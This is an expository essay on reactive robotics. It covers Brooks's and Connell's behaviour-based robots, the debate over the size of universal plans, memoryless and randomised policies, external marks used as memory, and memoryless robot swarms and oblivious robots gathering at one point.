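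Brooks wrote that Herbert's behaviours had no internal communication, only sensors on one side and a network that settled conflicts on the other. This is almost true of the arm. A fixed order of priority determines which command reaches the motors. For instance, BOUNCE overrides DESCEND, which prevents the hand from pressing into the table. EXCESS, the behaviour that limits grip force, is a small exception. It monitors the finger speed set by other behaviours' commands, because otherwise its own command could leave the hand stuck open or closed.

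Connell says that the controller worked on the real arm and could collect cans from a variety of surfaces. His 1988 account is good evidence that fifteen simple behaviours can collect a can, but it does not count attempts or failures, so it gives little evidence of how often they succeed.

### Timers and memory

Strictly speaking, these robots are not purely reactive. Some of Herbert's behaviours are, or nearly so. GRAB closes the fingers while something breaks their beam, regardless of what happened before. But EXTEND and STOP depend on events that have already ended. EXTEND keeps pushing the hand forward for a short time after the can has disappeared from the beams, and STOP holds the arm still for a while after the finger beam changes.

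EXTEND needs its timer when the hand rises above the can. Without it, EXTEND would stop as soon as the beams passed over the top. DESCEND would then lower the hand until the beams hit the can again, and OVER would send it back up. The hand would probably bob up and down in front of the can instead of passing over it. The timer is a very small memory, like the bit that the forgetful cart needed, but the robot can't complete the task without it.

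Other robots in the group remembered more. Squirt, which had a volume of about 20 cubic centimetres, hid in dark corners and listened with two microphones. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it moved in the direction the noise had come from and looked for a new hiding place there, so it had to store the direction during the silence. Toto built a map. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, one of a set of identical behaviours became the record of that place, and links formed between the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. When somebody pressed a button to send Toto to a place, activity spread from the goal along these links and guided the robot there.

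So the robots support the claim that simple machines with a little memory each can produce sensible behaviour without a central model or planner, which is weaker than the claim that purely reactive parts can. Most of Herbert's arm could have worked with even less memory, but Toto needed its map to go to different places on request.

### Goals in the eye of the beholder

Brooks pointed out that "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges" when simpler behaviours without goals interact. The survey page *Brooks* attributes to him the stronger view that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholder" and arises from an agent's interaction with its environment, rather than being a property of the agent in isolation.

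One program, for example, used two visual routines to make a robot follow moving objects. The first tracked a blob in the camera image but often lost it. The second detected motion but produced many false signals, especially when the robot itself was moving. Because the program switched routines whenever one failed, the robot reliably followed a radio-controlled car, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. The program had no representation of a notebook, or of any object that remained the same from one moment to the next, even though somebody watching would say that the robot was following the notebook.

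The example shows that two unreliable parts can form a reliable whole, and that an observer's description need not match anything inside the robot. The description still reflects something the robot did, since it kept near the notebook as it moved and would not have done so with the routines switched off. The observer adds the assumption that the robot has a concept of the thing it follows.

Jordanous quotes Brooks as allowing partial models but rejecting explicit representations of goals, and complete models whose symbols correspond one-to-one with things in the world. Toto's map is therefore consistent with his position, and so is the information stored for Herbert's arm, which consisted of seven yes-or-no facts about the position of the hand. Four located the hand relative to its parking place, and the other three recorded whether it had reached the top, near or far edge of its working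 area.

He was less willing to let critics test these systems with unusual cases. People often told him that some change to a robot's surroundings would make it do the wrong thing. He replied that designing for unlikely puzzles makes a system more complicated and less robust in ordinary conditions. This is reasonable advice for an engineer who wants a robot that works. But changing a system's circumstances is also the best way to find out whether it pursues a goal flexibly or only appears to, so without such tests we don't know how high a standard of goal-directed behaviour the robots meet.

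Herbert easily meets Kelemen's lowest standard, because it avoids collisions among moving people and could do other things instead. Its fixed priorities prevent its commands from overriding one another in a circle, so it is consistent in a narrow sense, though it never compares one can with another. It is somewhat flexible, since it can reach a can by various routes on desks of different heights, but collecting cans is the only goal it can pursue.

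### Who supplied the rationality?

Herbert's behaviours fit together because Connell designed them to. HOIST lifts a can before pulling it back because a can dragged straight back might hit the desk. EDGE, the last of the fifteen behaviours, stops the hand from reaching so far out that it could no longer rise straight up for HOIST. Connell anticipated these problems when writing the two behaviours, neither of which anticipates anything itself.

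Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling made this division of labour explicit in the 1980s with an approach called situated automata. The designer describes in a logical language what the machine should achieve and how its surroundings behave. A program called a compiler then turns this description into a circuit. The circuit responds to its inputs within a fixed time and does no reasoning, because the designer and the compiler did the reasoning beforehand.

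The toy beetle makes a small example. The designer writes that the toy should stay on the table, that its front drops only at an edge, and that turning at an edge prevents a fall. The result is a circuit with one input and two outputs:

turn = front has dropped
advance = front has not dropped

The circuit contains no statement about tables or falling, but Rosenschein and Kaelbling gave a precise sense in which such a machine has knowledge. It knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation in which it could be in its current state. On a flat table, the toy is in the "dropped" state only at an edge, so when it is in that state it knows that it is at an edge. On a bumpy table, it may be in the same state in the middle, so it no longer knows this, although nothing inside it has changed. The circuit's knowledge therefore depends on whether the designer described the surroundings correctly.

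Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, concluded more generally that rationality is a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer. He started from the problem that decision theory recommends the plan with the highest expected value but ignores the time needed to find it. A speed chess player may have all the information needed to choose the best move and still run out of time before working it out. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had suggested in 1991 that the designer should instead look for the program that performs best on the available hardware. The designer then makes the choice between alternatives, and the program simply runs.

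Tash accepted the obvious objection that this only moves the difficult calculation from the agent to the designer. Finding the best speed-chess program for a given computer can be as hard as finding the best moves. A higher level of the program could decide which calculations are worth doing, but somebody has to choose how that level simplifies the problem, and choosing well may be harder still. Tash concluded that neither the agent nor the designer can completely judge its own rationality. The designer's choices can be judged only from outside, by treating the designer as another agent with its own assumptions.

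By this standard, one would judge Herbert's controller against others that could run on the same eight processors. A planner that built a detailed three-dimensional model might in principle choose better movements but still collect fewer cans, because it would be too slow. This is a good argument for reactive control on weak hardware, but the credit belongs to the choice of controller. Connell also reports no comparison with other controllers on the same processors.

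Tash's view also makes these designers sound more deliberate than they were. Connell wrote HOME for one purpose and later discovered its second use. Jordanous quotes Brooks describing his robots as "patch upon patch upon kludge" (a kludge is a clumsy repair that works). Much of the fit between Herbert's behaviours and its surroundings came from running the robot, watching it fail and changing it.

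If trial and error can do this much, the process may not need a designer who reasons. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey distinguishes explicit reasoning from design that suits its function as if someone had reasoned about it, much as Simon distinguished deliberation from suitable behaviour. A dolphin's shape is close to ideal for swimming, but natural selection produced it without reasoning. Harvey's group likewise used artificial evolution to design control systems for robots.

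Without Harvey's distinction, the argument about the designer would make rationality depend on a designer who reasons, and no animal's behaviour could be rational until a person assessed it. Herbert, the dolphin and the truss-building robots were each shaped by a process that produced variants and kept the ones that worked better. Connell did this by debugging, natural selection by differences in survival, and the learning algorithm by rewards.

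Still, neither a designer nor natural selection supplies everything. Connell could not have known where a particular can would stand, how high the desk would be or what else would be on it. Herbert got these details from its sensors as it worked, and the desk stopped its hand at the right height. Connell supplied general assumptions, such as that cans stand on surfaces and that a stationary arm should retreat. Herbert could deal with a desk nobody had planned for as long as these assumptions held, but it could not replace them if they failed.

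### Layers in later robots

Brooks hoped that adding layers would eventually lead to human-level intelligence. He argued that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and act, because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and react to their surroundings, but only about 15 million more to get from the immediate predecessors of the great apes to people, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. However, evolution is not directed towards reasoning, so the time before reasoning appeared is a poor measure of how hard it is to build. Brooks considered another objection, that progress sped up because symbols were the crucial invention, and answered that robots based on symbols had performed worse than his own.

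Later robotics kept the fast reactions but still used models. In 2020, Jordanous pointed to KnowRob and RoboEarth, two projects that give robots stored knowledge about objects and tasks, as examples of the approach Brooks had opposed. In February 2025, the company Figure announced Helix, a controller for humanoid robots that combines two neural networks running at different speeds. The slower one interprets camera images and spoken or written instructions several times a second and passes its results to the faster one, which adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. The fast network reacts much as Brooks's lower layers did, but engineers trained it instead of wiring it by hand, and it depends on the slower network's interpretation of the scene to determine what the robot should do.

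## What fixed reactions cannot do

Herbert could collect a can from a desk that nobody had planned for, and Brooks expected that adding layers would take the approach much further. Critics thought it would fail however well it was engineered. They argued that a table of reactions for a complicated world would be impossibly large, and that a creature that reacted only to what it sensed would be helpless whenever something out of sight mattered. Machine learning researchers added that such a creature would confuse situations that look the same but need different actions.

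### The size of the table

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Schoppers proposed that a planning program work out a robot's reactions in advance. One of his examples was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. The finished "universal plan" gives the robot an immediate act for whatever situation the baby creates. The plan is a function from situations to acts, which is also how Wooldridge defines a purely reactive agent.

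Two years later Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, attacked the idea with a counting argument. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and any combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations, and the table needs an entry for each. Engineers don't have to store the table row by row, because a circuit of logic gates can compute the act from the readings, so Ginsberg counted circuits too. A gate with two inputs can be of 16 types, and each input can come from any sensor or any gate. With g gates and a possible acts, there are at most

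16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

circuits, but there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) universal plans. If there are far fewer circuits of a given size than plans, most plans need a larger circuit. For a robot with a single act, which it either performs or doesn't, the formula gives these figures:

| Sensors | Situations | Gates that most plans need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | at least 63 |
| 20 | about a million | at least 31,000 or so |
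| 30 | about a billion | at least 20 million or so |

Accepting roughly suitable actions doesn't help, because the table already covers only the simplest possible decision, whether to act at all. Ginsberg accepted approximate tables for walking or playing a video game, and he thought it practical to prepare for every reasonably likely event. But he held that an agent must still do some thinking when it acts.

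Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument is not specific to reactions. It proves that most functions of n inputs need huge circuits, whatever the inputs stand for, so it would also show that vision is impossible because images have too many pixels. Vision is possible because images are far from arbitrary. Ginsberg had already noticed that, taken alone, the argument rules out planning too, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. He answered that people do figure out what to do, and that a program might imitate them if the world is predictable enough.

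Both sides therefore rely on the world being regular, but they disagree about whether a short list of reactions can capture the regularities. In chess it probably can't. The rules fit on a page, but moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely, so a table of good moves would be enormous even though a program that searches for them can be short.

### Spelling "fruitcake"

Ginsberg's test case was a set of nine labelled blocks that a robot has to stack so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 (9!) ways. Nils Nilsson wrote a universal plan for this task, but he gave the robot sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Given those sensors, Ginsberg found the success unsurprising. Nilsson's plan has the same weakness as Kelemen's beetle, whose joined machine can detect the edge only because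 Kelemen assumes it can.

Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. Its control circuit has only 152 gates, and it copies any stack of blocks. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit obtains its information through a few visual markers, which are pointers that it can move around the image. It works as follows:

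1. Put a marker on any block, move it down to the block that rests on the table, and jump to the right until there is nothing further. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to be copied.
2. Find a block with the same label for the new stack.
3. If other blocks are on top of it, put the topmost one on the table, and repeat until the block is clear.
4. Add the block to the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up by one block. Stop if there is no block there, and otherwise go back to step 2.

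Blockhead can handle so many arrangements because it ignores most of the differences between them. When it clears a block, for example, it moves whatever blocks are in the way to the table, regardless of which ones they are.

Blockhead is not purely reactive, though. Its markers stay where the circuit puts them, so they are a form of memory. Chapman stressed this, and he also denied that Pengi, an earlier program he and Philip Agre built on similar lines, was reactive. Blockhead therefore shows that a system with a little memory can do without both a planner and an enormous circuit. In this task the memory reduces the number of gates. It supplies no missing information, because all the blocks are always in view. Chapman cites a similar result by John Tsotsos, in which a small amount of memory reduces the circuitry needed for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels. Blockhead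 also reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, so we learn little from it about how hard it would be to find them in a real image.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended his plans as stored reactions for whole classes of situations, which take up more space but save time when the robot has to act. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) rejected the assumption that the sensors are independent. In a world of blocks, for instance, A can't be on B while B is on A. Schoppers estimated that a plan for a world with w states grows on average as w/log w. N blocks have about Nᴺ states, yet his actual plans grew only as N³. For nine blocks, ignoring constant factors, that is 729 rather than 387 million.

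The saving comes from variables. A robot needs only one reaction to move x to the table if x is on top of the block it wants, whichever block x happens to be. Schoppers's general formula raises w/log w to the power

1 / logₚ(p + (b − 1)v)

where p is the number of conditions for each act, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of things that could fill each variable. Without variables, v is 0, the power is 1 and nothing is saved. With p = 3, v = 1 and b = 7, the logarithm is 2 and the power is 1/2, so a plan that would have had a million parts has about a thousand. But the robot must still be able to pick out the right x when it acts. Blockhead's markers did that job, and in another robot the sensors would have to.

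*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguished plans that specify an act for every situation from stored plans that cover only some. This narrowed the dispute, since an agent with stored plans for only some situations can still use a planner for the rest.

### When small and fast is impossible

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Backstrom judged that neither side had settled the matter rigorously. They proved that a universal plan cannot always be small and fast and still reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Small and fast here mean that the plan's size and running time grow only polynomially with the problem. The polynomial hierarchy is a standard ranking of hard problems, and few theorists expect it to collapse.

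The proof can be pictured as a robot facing a panel of switches and lamps. The robot can set each switch up or down, but only once. Each lamp depends on three switches, and the robot can light it if at least one of them is in the position that lamp requires. Some lamps are lit at the start, and the goal is to light the rest. Finding the right switch positions is an NP-complete problem called 3SAT. A small, fast universal plan that always succeeded when success was possible would solve this problem for every selection of unlit lamps by reacting to the panel one step at a time.

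A plan is easy to construct if it is allowed to be either huge or slow. Ginsberg's table is fast but huge. A small planner can instead work out a complete solution at every step, perform the first act and discard the rest, but this is slow. A planner that does this is purely reactive by Wooldridge's definition, although it is not a simple part.

The forgetful planner also has to find the shortest solution each time, or it may never reach its goal. Suppose the goal is to press a button, and an unrelated lamp stands beside it. When the lamp is on, the planner finds the solution "switch the lamp off, then press the button". When the lamp is off, it finds "switch the lamp on, then press the button". Either solution would work if the agent completed it, but an agent that plans again after every act will switch the lamp on and off for ever. If it remembered its plan, it would press the button.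 Keeping to a plan in this way is a small case of the commitment to a goal that Wooldridge asked for.

Memory doesn't remove the difficulty of the switch panel. Jonsson and Backstrom mention that Bart Selman briefly studied universal plans with internal states, and the results were not encouraging. They also point out that any problem with a fast method for finding shortest solutions has a small, fast universal plan. So the objection about size succeeds against using reactions for hard puzzles, but it is weak for tasks such as collecting cans, where the same few regularities recur.

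### Things out of sight

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, challenged Brooks on different grounds. He took up a question from Brooks and his colleagues about whether 97% of human activity can be done without concepts. Kirsh defined having a concept as being able to recognise a property that different things share and to consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept "red" can think of red apples and red paint even when neither is present.

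Kirsh conceded that fixed reactions can do a good deal. A person doing a jigsaw can work almost entirely by eye, because whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. A robot might recognise every door in a building from two opposite corners of the frame, as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door. Kirsh called such behaviour situation-determined. It works only if the present scene contains enough cues and if acts that seem right locally don't lead into traps. The switch panel fails the second condition, because one wrong setting can make the goal unreachable.

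Much of ordinary life breaks one or the other. Kirsh listed following a recipe, working out how much paper a parcel needs, most conversation, preparing for dangers that are still out of sight, and dealing with other people, whose behaviour one may have to predict. The right amount of water and number of cups for tea depend on guests who may be in another room. A driver choosing between the boulevard and the highway has to consider roads she can't see yet. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect him to be on crutches, and so can recognise him from a distance.

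According to Kirsh, Brooks held that searching organised memories takes too long for most actions, and that a creature can instead treat the world as external memory and look up what it needs. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) suggested that researchers had expected otherwise because the design of ordinary computers had shaped their models of thought. He argued that biological intelligence is completely different.

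The argument about speed is not very strong. Kirsh pointed out that a speaker chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second, so at least some use of concepts is fast. The history of computers might explain why people believed in internal models, but it isn't evidence that an agent could make tea for six without them.

A reactive system can do more by using the world as memory than Kirsh allowed. If the guests are already sitting down, a reactive helper could put a cup in front of each of them, collect the cups on a tray, and pour one cupful of water into the kettle for each cup. The helper doesn't need to count the guests, because there is one cup on the tray for each of them. Somebody had to devise this procedure, though, as Connell did for Herbert. If the guests are due in an hour, nothing in the house corresponds to their number unless somebody has left a note or laid the table.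 Toto, a robot from Brooks's own group, could travel to a place out of sight only because it had stored a map.

Kirsh's examples therefore show that sensible behaviour often depends on information about absent things. It is less clear whether that information must take the form of concepts, since neither the cups nor the links in Toto's map are concepts in his sense. His best case for concepts is the friend on crutches, where a single new fact changes how one should respond to many scenes. Without something like a concept of the friend, somebody would have to revise each of those reactions separately.

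### Places that look alike

Sometimes an agent has seen everything relevant, but too long ago to act on it. The forgetful cart has this problem, as a corridor of five squares shows. The squares are numbered 0 to 4, with the unloading place at 0 and the loading place at 4. As before, the cart can't sense its load, and squares 1, 2 and 3 look the same to it. It starts empty at 0 and has to fetch a load from 4 and bring it back. It recognises the ends and can only go one way from each, so its rule only has to determine what it does in the middle.

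A fixed rule fails here too. Always going right leaves the cart shuttling between squares 3 and 4, and always going left never gets it past square 1.

Choosing at random does better. Suppose the cart goes right with probability p, and let hᵢ be the average number of moves it needs to get from square i to square i + 1 for the first time. From square 0 it takes one move, so h₀ = 1. From a middle square, a move to the left means that the cart first has to return to i and then try again:

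hᵢ = 1 + (1 − p)(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)

With a fair coin this simplifies to hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + 2, so the four stages take 1, 3, 5 and 7 moves, or 16 in total. The return journey also takes 16 on average. The same equation gives the results for a biased coin:

| Rule in the middle squares | Moves out | Moves back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 4 | never arrives | never finishes |
| right 90% of the time | 4.7 | 1,840 | about 1,845 |
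| right 60% of the time | 10.4 | 28.8 | about 39 |
| fair coin | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| one bit of memory | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A bias that speeds up one leg slows down the other by more, so the fair coin is the best memoryless rule for this task. Its disadvantage compared with one bit of memory grows with distance. If the ends are n moves apart, a round trip takes 2n² moves on average with the coin and 2n with the bit. For a corridor 100 moves long, that is 20,000 moves compared with 200.

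The corridor illustrates how a memoryless rule that chooses at random can perform significantly better than any fixed one when an agent can't observe everything relevant. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan published this result in 1994, and Peshkin and colleagues report it. Littman proved the same year that finding the best memoryless rule is NP-hard, but that difficulty doesn't arise here because the cart has only one decision to make.

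One can't in general improve a memoryless rule by judging each reaction separately. The value of going left in the middle depends on how often the cart is loaded when it is there, which depends on the rest of its rule. This is why some standard learning methods do badly on these problems. But Littman's result concerns the hardest cases. Peshkin and colleagues cite experiments by John Loch and Satinder Singh in which a suitable learning method often performed very well without memory.

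### Marks on the floor

Peshkin and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to use an external bit, starting from small random preferences among its actions. Going down their five-location corridor and back takes eight moves, and writing the bit takes another step, so the best possible total is nine. They ran two learning methods 50 times each, for 1,000 trials per run. Most runs settled on nine steps, although a few reached nine and then got worse.

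A second version had two loading places and a penalty for loading at the wrong one. One method, VAPS, consistently came close to the best result. The other, SARSA, did not, because after a bad trial it lowered its estimate of every act along the way, including the sensible ones. So the ability to write doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn what to write.

Their bit is part of the program's input wherever the cart is. Marks on the floor are more clearly outside the agent, and they are enough even if the cart senses only the square it is on. It needs four reactions:

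| What the cart senses | What it does |
|---|---|
| the unloading place | unloads anything it carries, moves right |
| an unmarked middle square | marks it, moves right |
| a marked middle square | wipes off the mark, moves left |
| the loading place | loads if it is empty, moves left |

The cart marks squares 1, 2 and 3 on the way out and wipes the marks off on the way back, so the corridor is clean for the next trip. The journey takes eight moves, the same as with one bit of inner memory. The same four reactions work in a corridor of any length.

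This memory can survive some damage. Suppose somebody wipes the mark off square 2 while the cart is loading. The cart comes back as far as square 2, turns round, marks squares 2 and 3, and visits the loading place again. It then returns to the start, having made four extra moves.

Sharing the corridor causes more trouble, because a second cart that set out just behind the first would find a mark on square 1, wipe it off and go back empty. In the colony for aⁿbⁿ, sharing is useful because the letter that one component leaves in the shared string triggers the other. Whether a shared mark helps or harms depends on whether the components' reactions are compatible. Organisms without neurons also use such marks. Martin and colleagues cite research on slime moulds, which use an externalised spatial memory to navigate complicated surroundings.

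External memory can also bring back the problem of table size. If an agent sees ten bits at once, each of its percepts splits into 1,024, and a table with three rows becomes one with 3,072. The cart avoids this because it sees only one mark at a time, but it has to travel to a mark to read it.

Even on an unlimited floor, one such part is not equivalent to a computer if it can read and write only the square it is on. It is then a Turing machine with a single internal state, and Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that no such machine can be universal, while two states are enough. A part that can also read and write the neighbouring squares avoids this limit, because it can write the missing state on the next square before it moves there.

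### Where the limit lies

A purely reactive part with a fixed rule f performs the same act, f(p), in every situation that gives it the percept p. If the part can also sense a mark m, its act is f(p, m), and it can respond differently to situations with the same percept if their marks differ.

The marks can differ usefully only if some part sensed a relevant difference earlier and could record it. If somebody puts the cart down on square 2 of a clean corridor, it goes right, even if it is already carrying a load. An inner bit would not help, because nothing the cart has sensed depends on whether it is loaded. A helper has the same problem with the guests due in an hour if it has neither met them nor found a note.

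By changing its surroundings, a reactive part can thus regain the use of its own past, and of other parts' pasts, to the extent that traces remain where it will find them. The switch panel is a different problem, because the robot can see the whole panel and the difficulty is computing the right settings. Reactive parts could use marks as scratch paper to try out combinations before touching a switch, but with many switches the search could take impossibly long, as it could for a planner.

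## Robot swarms without memory or arithmetic

Most of the robots described so far had some memory, even if only a timer. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, tested robots that fit the strict definition of a purely reactive part. The robots had to gather in one cluster without agreeing on a meeting place or leaving marks on the floor.

Each robot is a disc on two wheels, with one sensor at the front that reports whether another robot is straight ahead. The sensor gives no information about how far away that robot is. Since there are only two possible readings and the robot remembers nothing, four numbers describe everything it does: the speeds of its left and right wheels for each reading. A speed of 1 is full speed forwards and −1 is full speed backwards. The best controller that Gauci and colleagues found was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1):

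| Sensor reading | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| no robot ahead | −0.7 | −1 | backwards round a clockwise circle with a radius of 14.45 cm |
| robot ahead | 1 | −1 | clockwise turn on the spot |

The controller does no arithmetic, because it only selects one of two stored pairs of speeds.

### Why circling and turning bring robots together

The centre of the robot's circle is always 14.45 cm to its left. When the robot sees another robot, it turns right on the spot until the other robot is out of view. If you hold out your left arm and turn right, your hand swings forward, towards whatever you were facing. In the same way, the robot's turn moves the centre of its circle towards the other robot. It then drives round the new circle, sees the other robot again and shifts the circle a little further.

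If the other robot stands still, the size of the shift follows from the geometry. Let R be the radius of the circle and r the radius of the other robot. Let d be the distance from the centre of the circle to the other robot before the turn, and d′ the distance after it. Then

d′² = d² − 4Rr

The robot's circle drifts towards the other robot, although the robot itself never drives that way. The robots have a radius of 3.7 cm, so each turn, which takes about eight seconds, reduces d² by about 214. From 50 cm, the distance falls to 47.8 cm after one turn and 45.5 cm after two, and after ten turns the circle is close enough for the robots to collide. From 100 cm, this takes 45 turns, because the number of turns grows roughly with the square of the starting distance.

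### Searching for the four speeds

Gauci and colleagues found the speeds by trying every combination on a grid. Each of the four speeds could take 21 values from −1 to 1, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers. They tested each controller in 100 simulations with ten robots, for a total of more than 19 million simulations. The score penalised a swarm for being spread out, more heavily later in the run. As with Herbert, the reactions were sensible largely because of a search that the robots did not perform themselves.

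The best rule found by the search was one that a human designer might not have tried. It scored better than driving straight at any visible robot, which seems the obvious way to gather. When the robots started in a straight line instead of scattered over a square, a different controller scored best, although the original one gathered those robots too.

### Simulated and real swarms

The controller worked for groups much larger than the ten robots used in the search. In 100 simulations with 100 robots, every swarm formed a single cluster, the slowest in 663 seconds. Swarms of up to 1,000 robots also formed a single cluster in every simulation.

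These larger swarms first form several small clusters, which then move towards one another. If a robot on the edge of its cluster can't see another cluster, it tends to circle away and end up elsewhere on the edge, where it may see one. As many robots do this, the whole cluster moves slowly. Gauci and colleagues compare this movement to convection. The clusters' movement is a better candidate for emergence than a single robot's approach, because no robot's rule refers to clusters.

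The sensor needs a long range. With 100 robots scattered over a square 10 metres wide, cutting the range to about 4.2 metres made almost no difference. At 1.4 metres, the typical swarm ended up nearly as scattered as it had begun. The swarm tolerated noise better. Sensors could miss a robot or report one that wasn't there, and the swarm still gathered well as long as the probabilities of the two errors added up to less than about 0.6. (At a sum of 1, the readings contain no information.)

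Gauci and colleagues then ran 30 trials with 40 e-pucks, small research robots about 7 cm across, in a white-walled arena measuring 4 by 2.25 metres. After 15 minutes, all 40 robots were in one cluster in 27 of the trials. In two others, one robot was outside the cluster, and in the remaining trial the robots formed clusters of 25 and 15. On average, 98.6% of the robots were in the largest cluster.

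This is strong evidence that the method works on real machines, but the conditions were favourable. The walls kept the robots within a few metres of one another, and the experimenters sent the start signal again if a robot stopped. The sensor also did some processing, comparing the brightness of 15 camera pixels with a threshold.

### What is proved and what is only observed

Gauci and colleagues proved that one moving robot with unlimited sight always reaches a stationary one, and they offered a proof that two moving robots always meet. They also proved that if the sensor's range is limited, no choice of speeds can guarantee gathering, even when the robots start connected by a chain of neighbours within range. For larger swarms with unlimited sight, they had only observations.

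Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* that those observations do not hold from every starting position. They placed two robots back to back. Neither sees anyone, so both try to reverse, and each blocks the other. Several such pairs, spaced so that no robot sees another, stay stuck forever. Real e-pucks escape because slipping wheels and collisions upset the balance. A little noise does no harm and can free a stuck swarm. In simulations, swarms tolerated wrong readings up to 5% of the time, but with much more noise nearly all of them failed to finish within the 300-second limit. Gauci and colleagues had allowed 1,800 seconds, which may partly explain why their swarms seemed to tolerate more noise.

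Steinberg and Solovey (2025) proved in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* that no choice of the four speeds gathers every number of robots from every starting position. They sorted the controllers into 36 types, according to how a robot moves with and without another in view, and found a counterexample for each type. For instance, if robots drive straight at whatever they see, four robots that start as two pairs, with the robots in each pair touching and facing each other, will push against their partners forever.

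Steinberg and Solovey showed that under the 2014 controller, any even number of robots from four upwards, starting at random in a large enough area, has some chance of failing permanently. Their proofs assume perfect sensors, no slipping and robots that can't push each other along, so they don't contradict the results with e-pucks.

They also found a gap in the proof for two moving robots. The robots may drive round the same circle, on opposite sides, and never see each other. The 2014 controller failed in 4.24% of 10,000 simulated starts. Steinberg and Solovey proved that the obvious rule, which did badly with ten robots, always works for two. Each robot turns on the spot until the other is in view, then drives straight ahead.

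### Clustering, shepherding and keeping warm

*Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014) used the approach to gather objects. The sensor now distinguished objects from robots, so the controller had six speeds, chosen by an evolutionary search. The robots circle the objects and nudge them inwards. In ten trials, five real robots had ten minutes to gather 20 cylinders, and on average they brought 86.5% of them into one cluster. A single simulated robot can also cluster objects, so the task does not require a group. Adding robots can even make the clustering worse. When simulated robots could not tell one another from the objects, 40 of them did no better than robots that never moved. *Shepherding with robots that do not compute* (Özdemir, Gauci and Groß, 2017) simulated memoryless shepherds that gather moving "sheep" robots and take them to a place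 the user chooses. *Moving Mixtures of Active and Passive Elements with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Dosieah, Özdemir and colleagues) extended this to mixtures of moving robots and passive objects, also in simulation.

*Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) examines which group behaviours emerge among agents with one forward-facing yes-or-no sensor. *Emergent Cooperative Thermoregulation in Lunar Swarm Robotics* (2026) describes neural networks trained to control a swarm that gathers to survive. Networks without memory did almost as well as those with it. Of ten trained networks with memory, five did just as well when the experimenters erased the memory at every step, while the other five did much worse. So a controller's dependence on memory doesn't prove that the task requires it.

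### Robots that compute but do not remember

Theorists have studied a different kind of memoryless robot since the 1990s. *Distributed Anonymous Mobile Robots* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 1999) models each robot as a point that can see the exact positions of all the others. Each robot repeatedly looks at the others, computes a destination by a fixed rule, and moves there. The robots are identical and share no compass or map. A robot is called oblivious if its destination depends only on its latest look.

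Oblivious robots have no memory and are purely reactive, but they need not be simple. Their rule may require them to compute, for example, the smallest circle that encloses the whole swarm.

The robots don't control when they act. Under the fully synchronous schedule, every robot acts in every round. Under the semi-synchronous schedule, any selection of robots may act in a given round, as long as each robot keeps getting turns.

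Suppose two oblivious robots have to meet at exactly the same point. If each moves to the midpoint between them, they meet in one step when both act at the same time. If they take turns, each move only halves the distance, from 8 metres to 4, 2, 1 and so on, so it never reaches zero. If each moves to the other's position instead, they meet when only one acts, but they keep swapping places for ever if both always act at the same time.

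Suzuki and Yamashita proved that every fixed rule fails under some semi-synchronous schedule. The argument is simplest if the robots measure positions from where they stand, in the same units:

1. Let the robots' compasses point in opposite directions. If A sees B eight metres to A's north, then B sees A eight metres to B's north. The two views are always identical in this way, wherever the robots are.
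2. Both robots have the same rule and no memory, so the rule gives them the same instruction.
3. If the instruction takes a robot exactly to the other's position, let both act. They swap places and are still apart.
4. If the instruction is anything else, including staying put, let only the robot that has waited longer act. It doesn't land on the other robot, which hasn't moved, so they are still apart.
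5. The compasses still point in opposite directions, so the same reasoning applies in the next round. Both robots keep getting turns, and they never meet.

The proof works only for deterministic rules. Suppose each active robot tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or go to the other's position, which it can reach in one move. If the schedule doesn't depend on the tosses, the robots have an even chance of meeting in each round, whether one or both are active. Randomness can make up for missing memory here, as it did for the forgetful cart.

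*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives two other remedies. A robot with memory can go to the midpoint and, if it moved alone, wait there for the other. Robots that agree on which way is north can meet at the more northerly of their two positions. *Minimum algorithm sizes for the gathering and related problems* (2023) instead lets the robots have different rules from each other.

Three or more oblivious robots can always meet. In Suzuki and Yamashita's method, the robots first move until exactly one point holds more than one robot, and then the rest head for that point. The robots on it serve as a landmark, so the swarm's own arrangement is its external memory. Two robots can't use this method because they would have to meet to make the landmark. *When Robots Crash* (2026) makes the method more robust with a rule for robots on a grid. From suitable starting arrangements, the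 rule brings all the working robots to one designated meeting point even if all but two break down.

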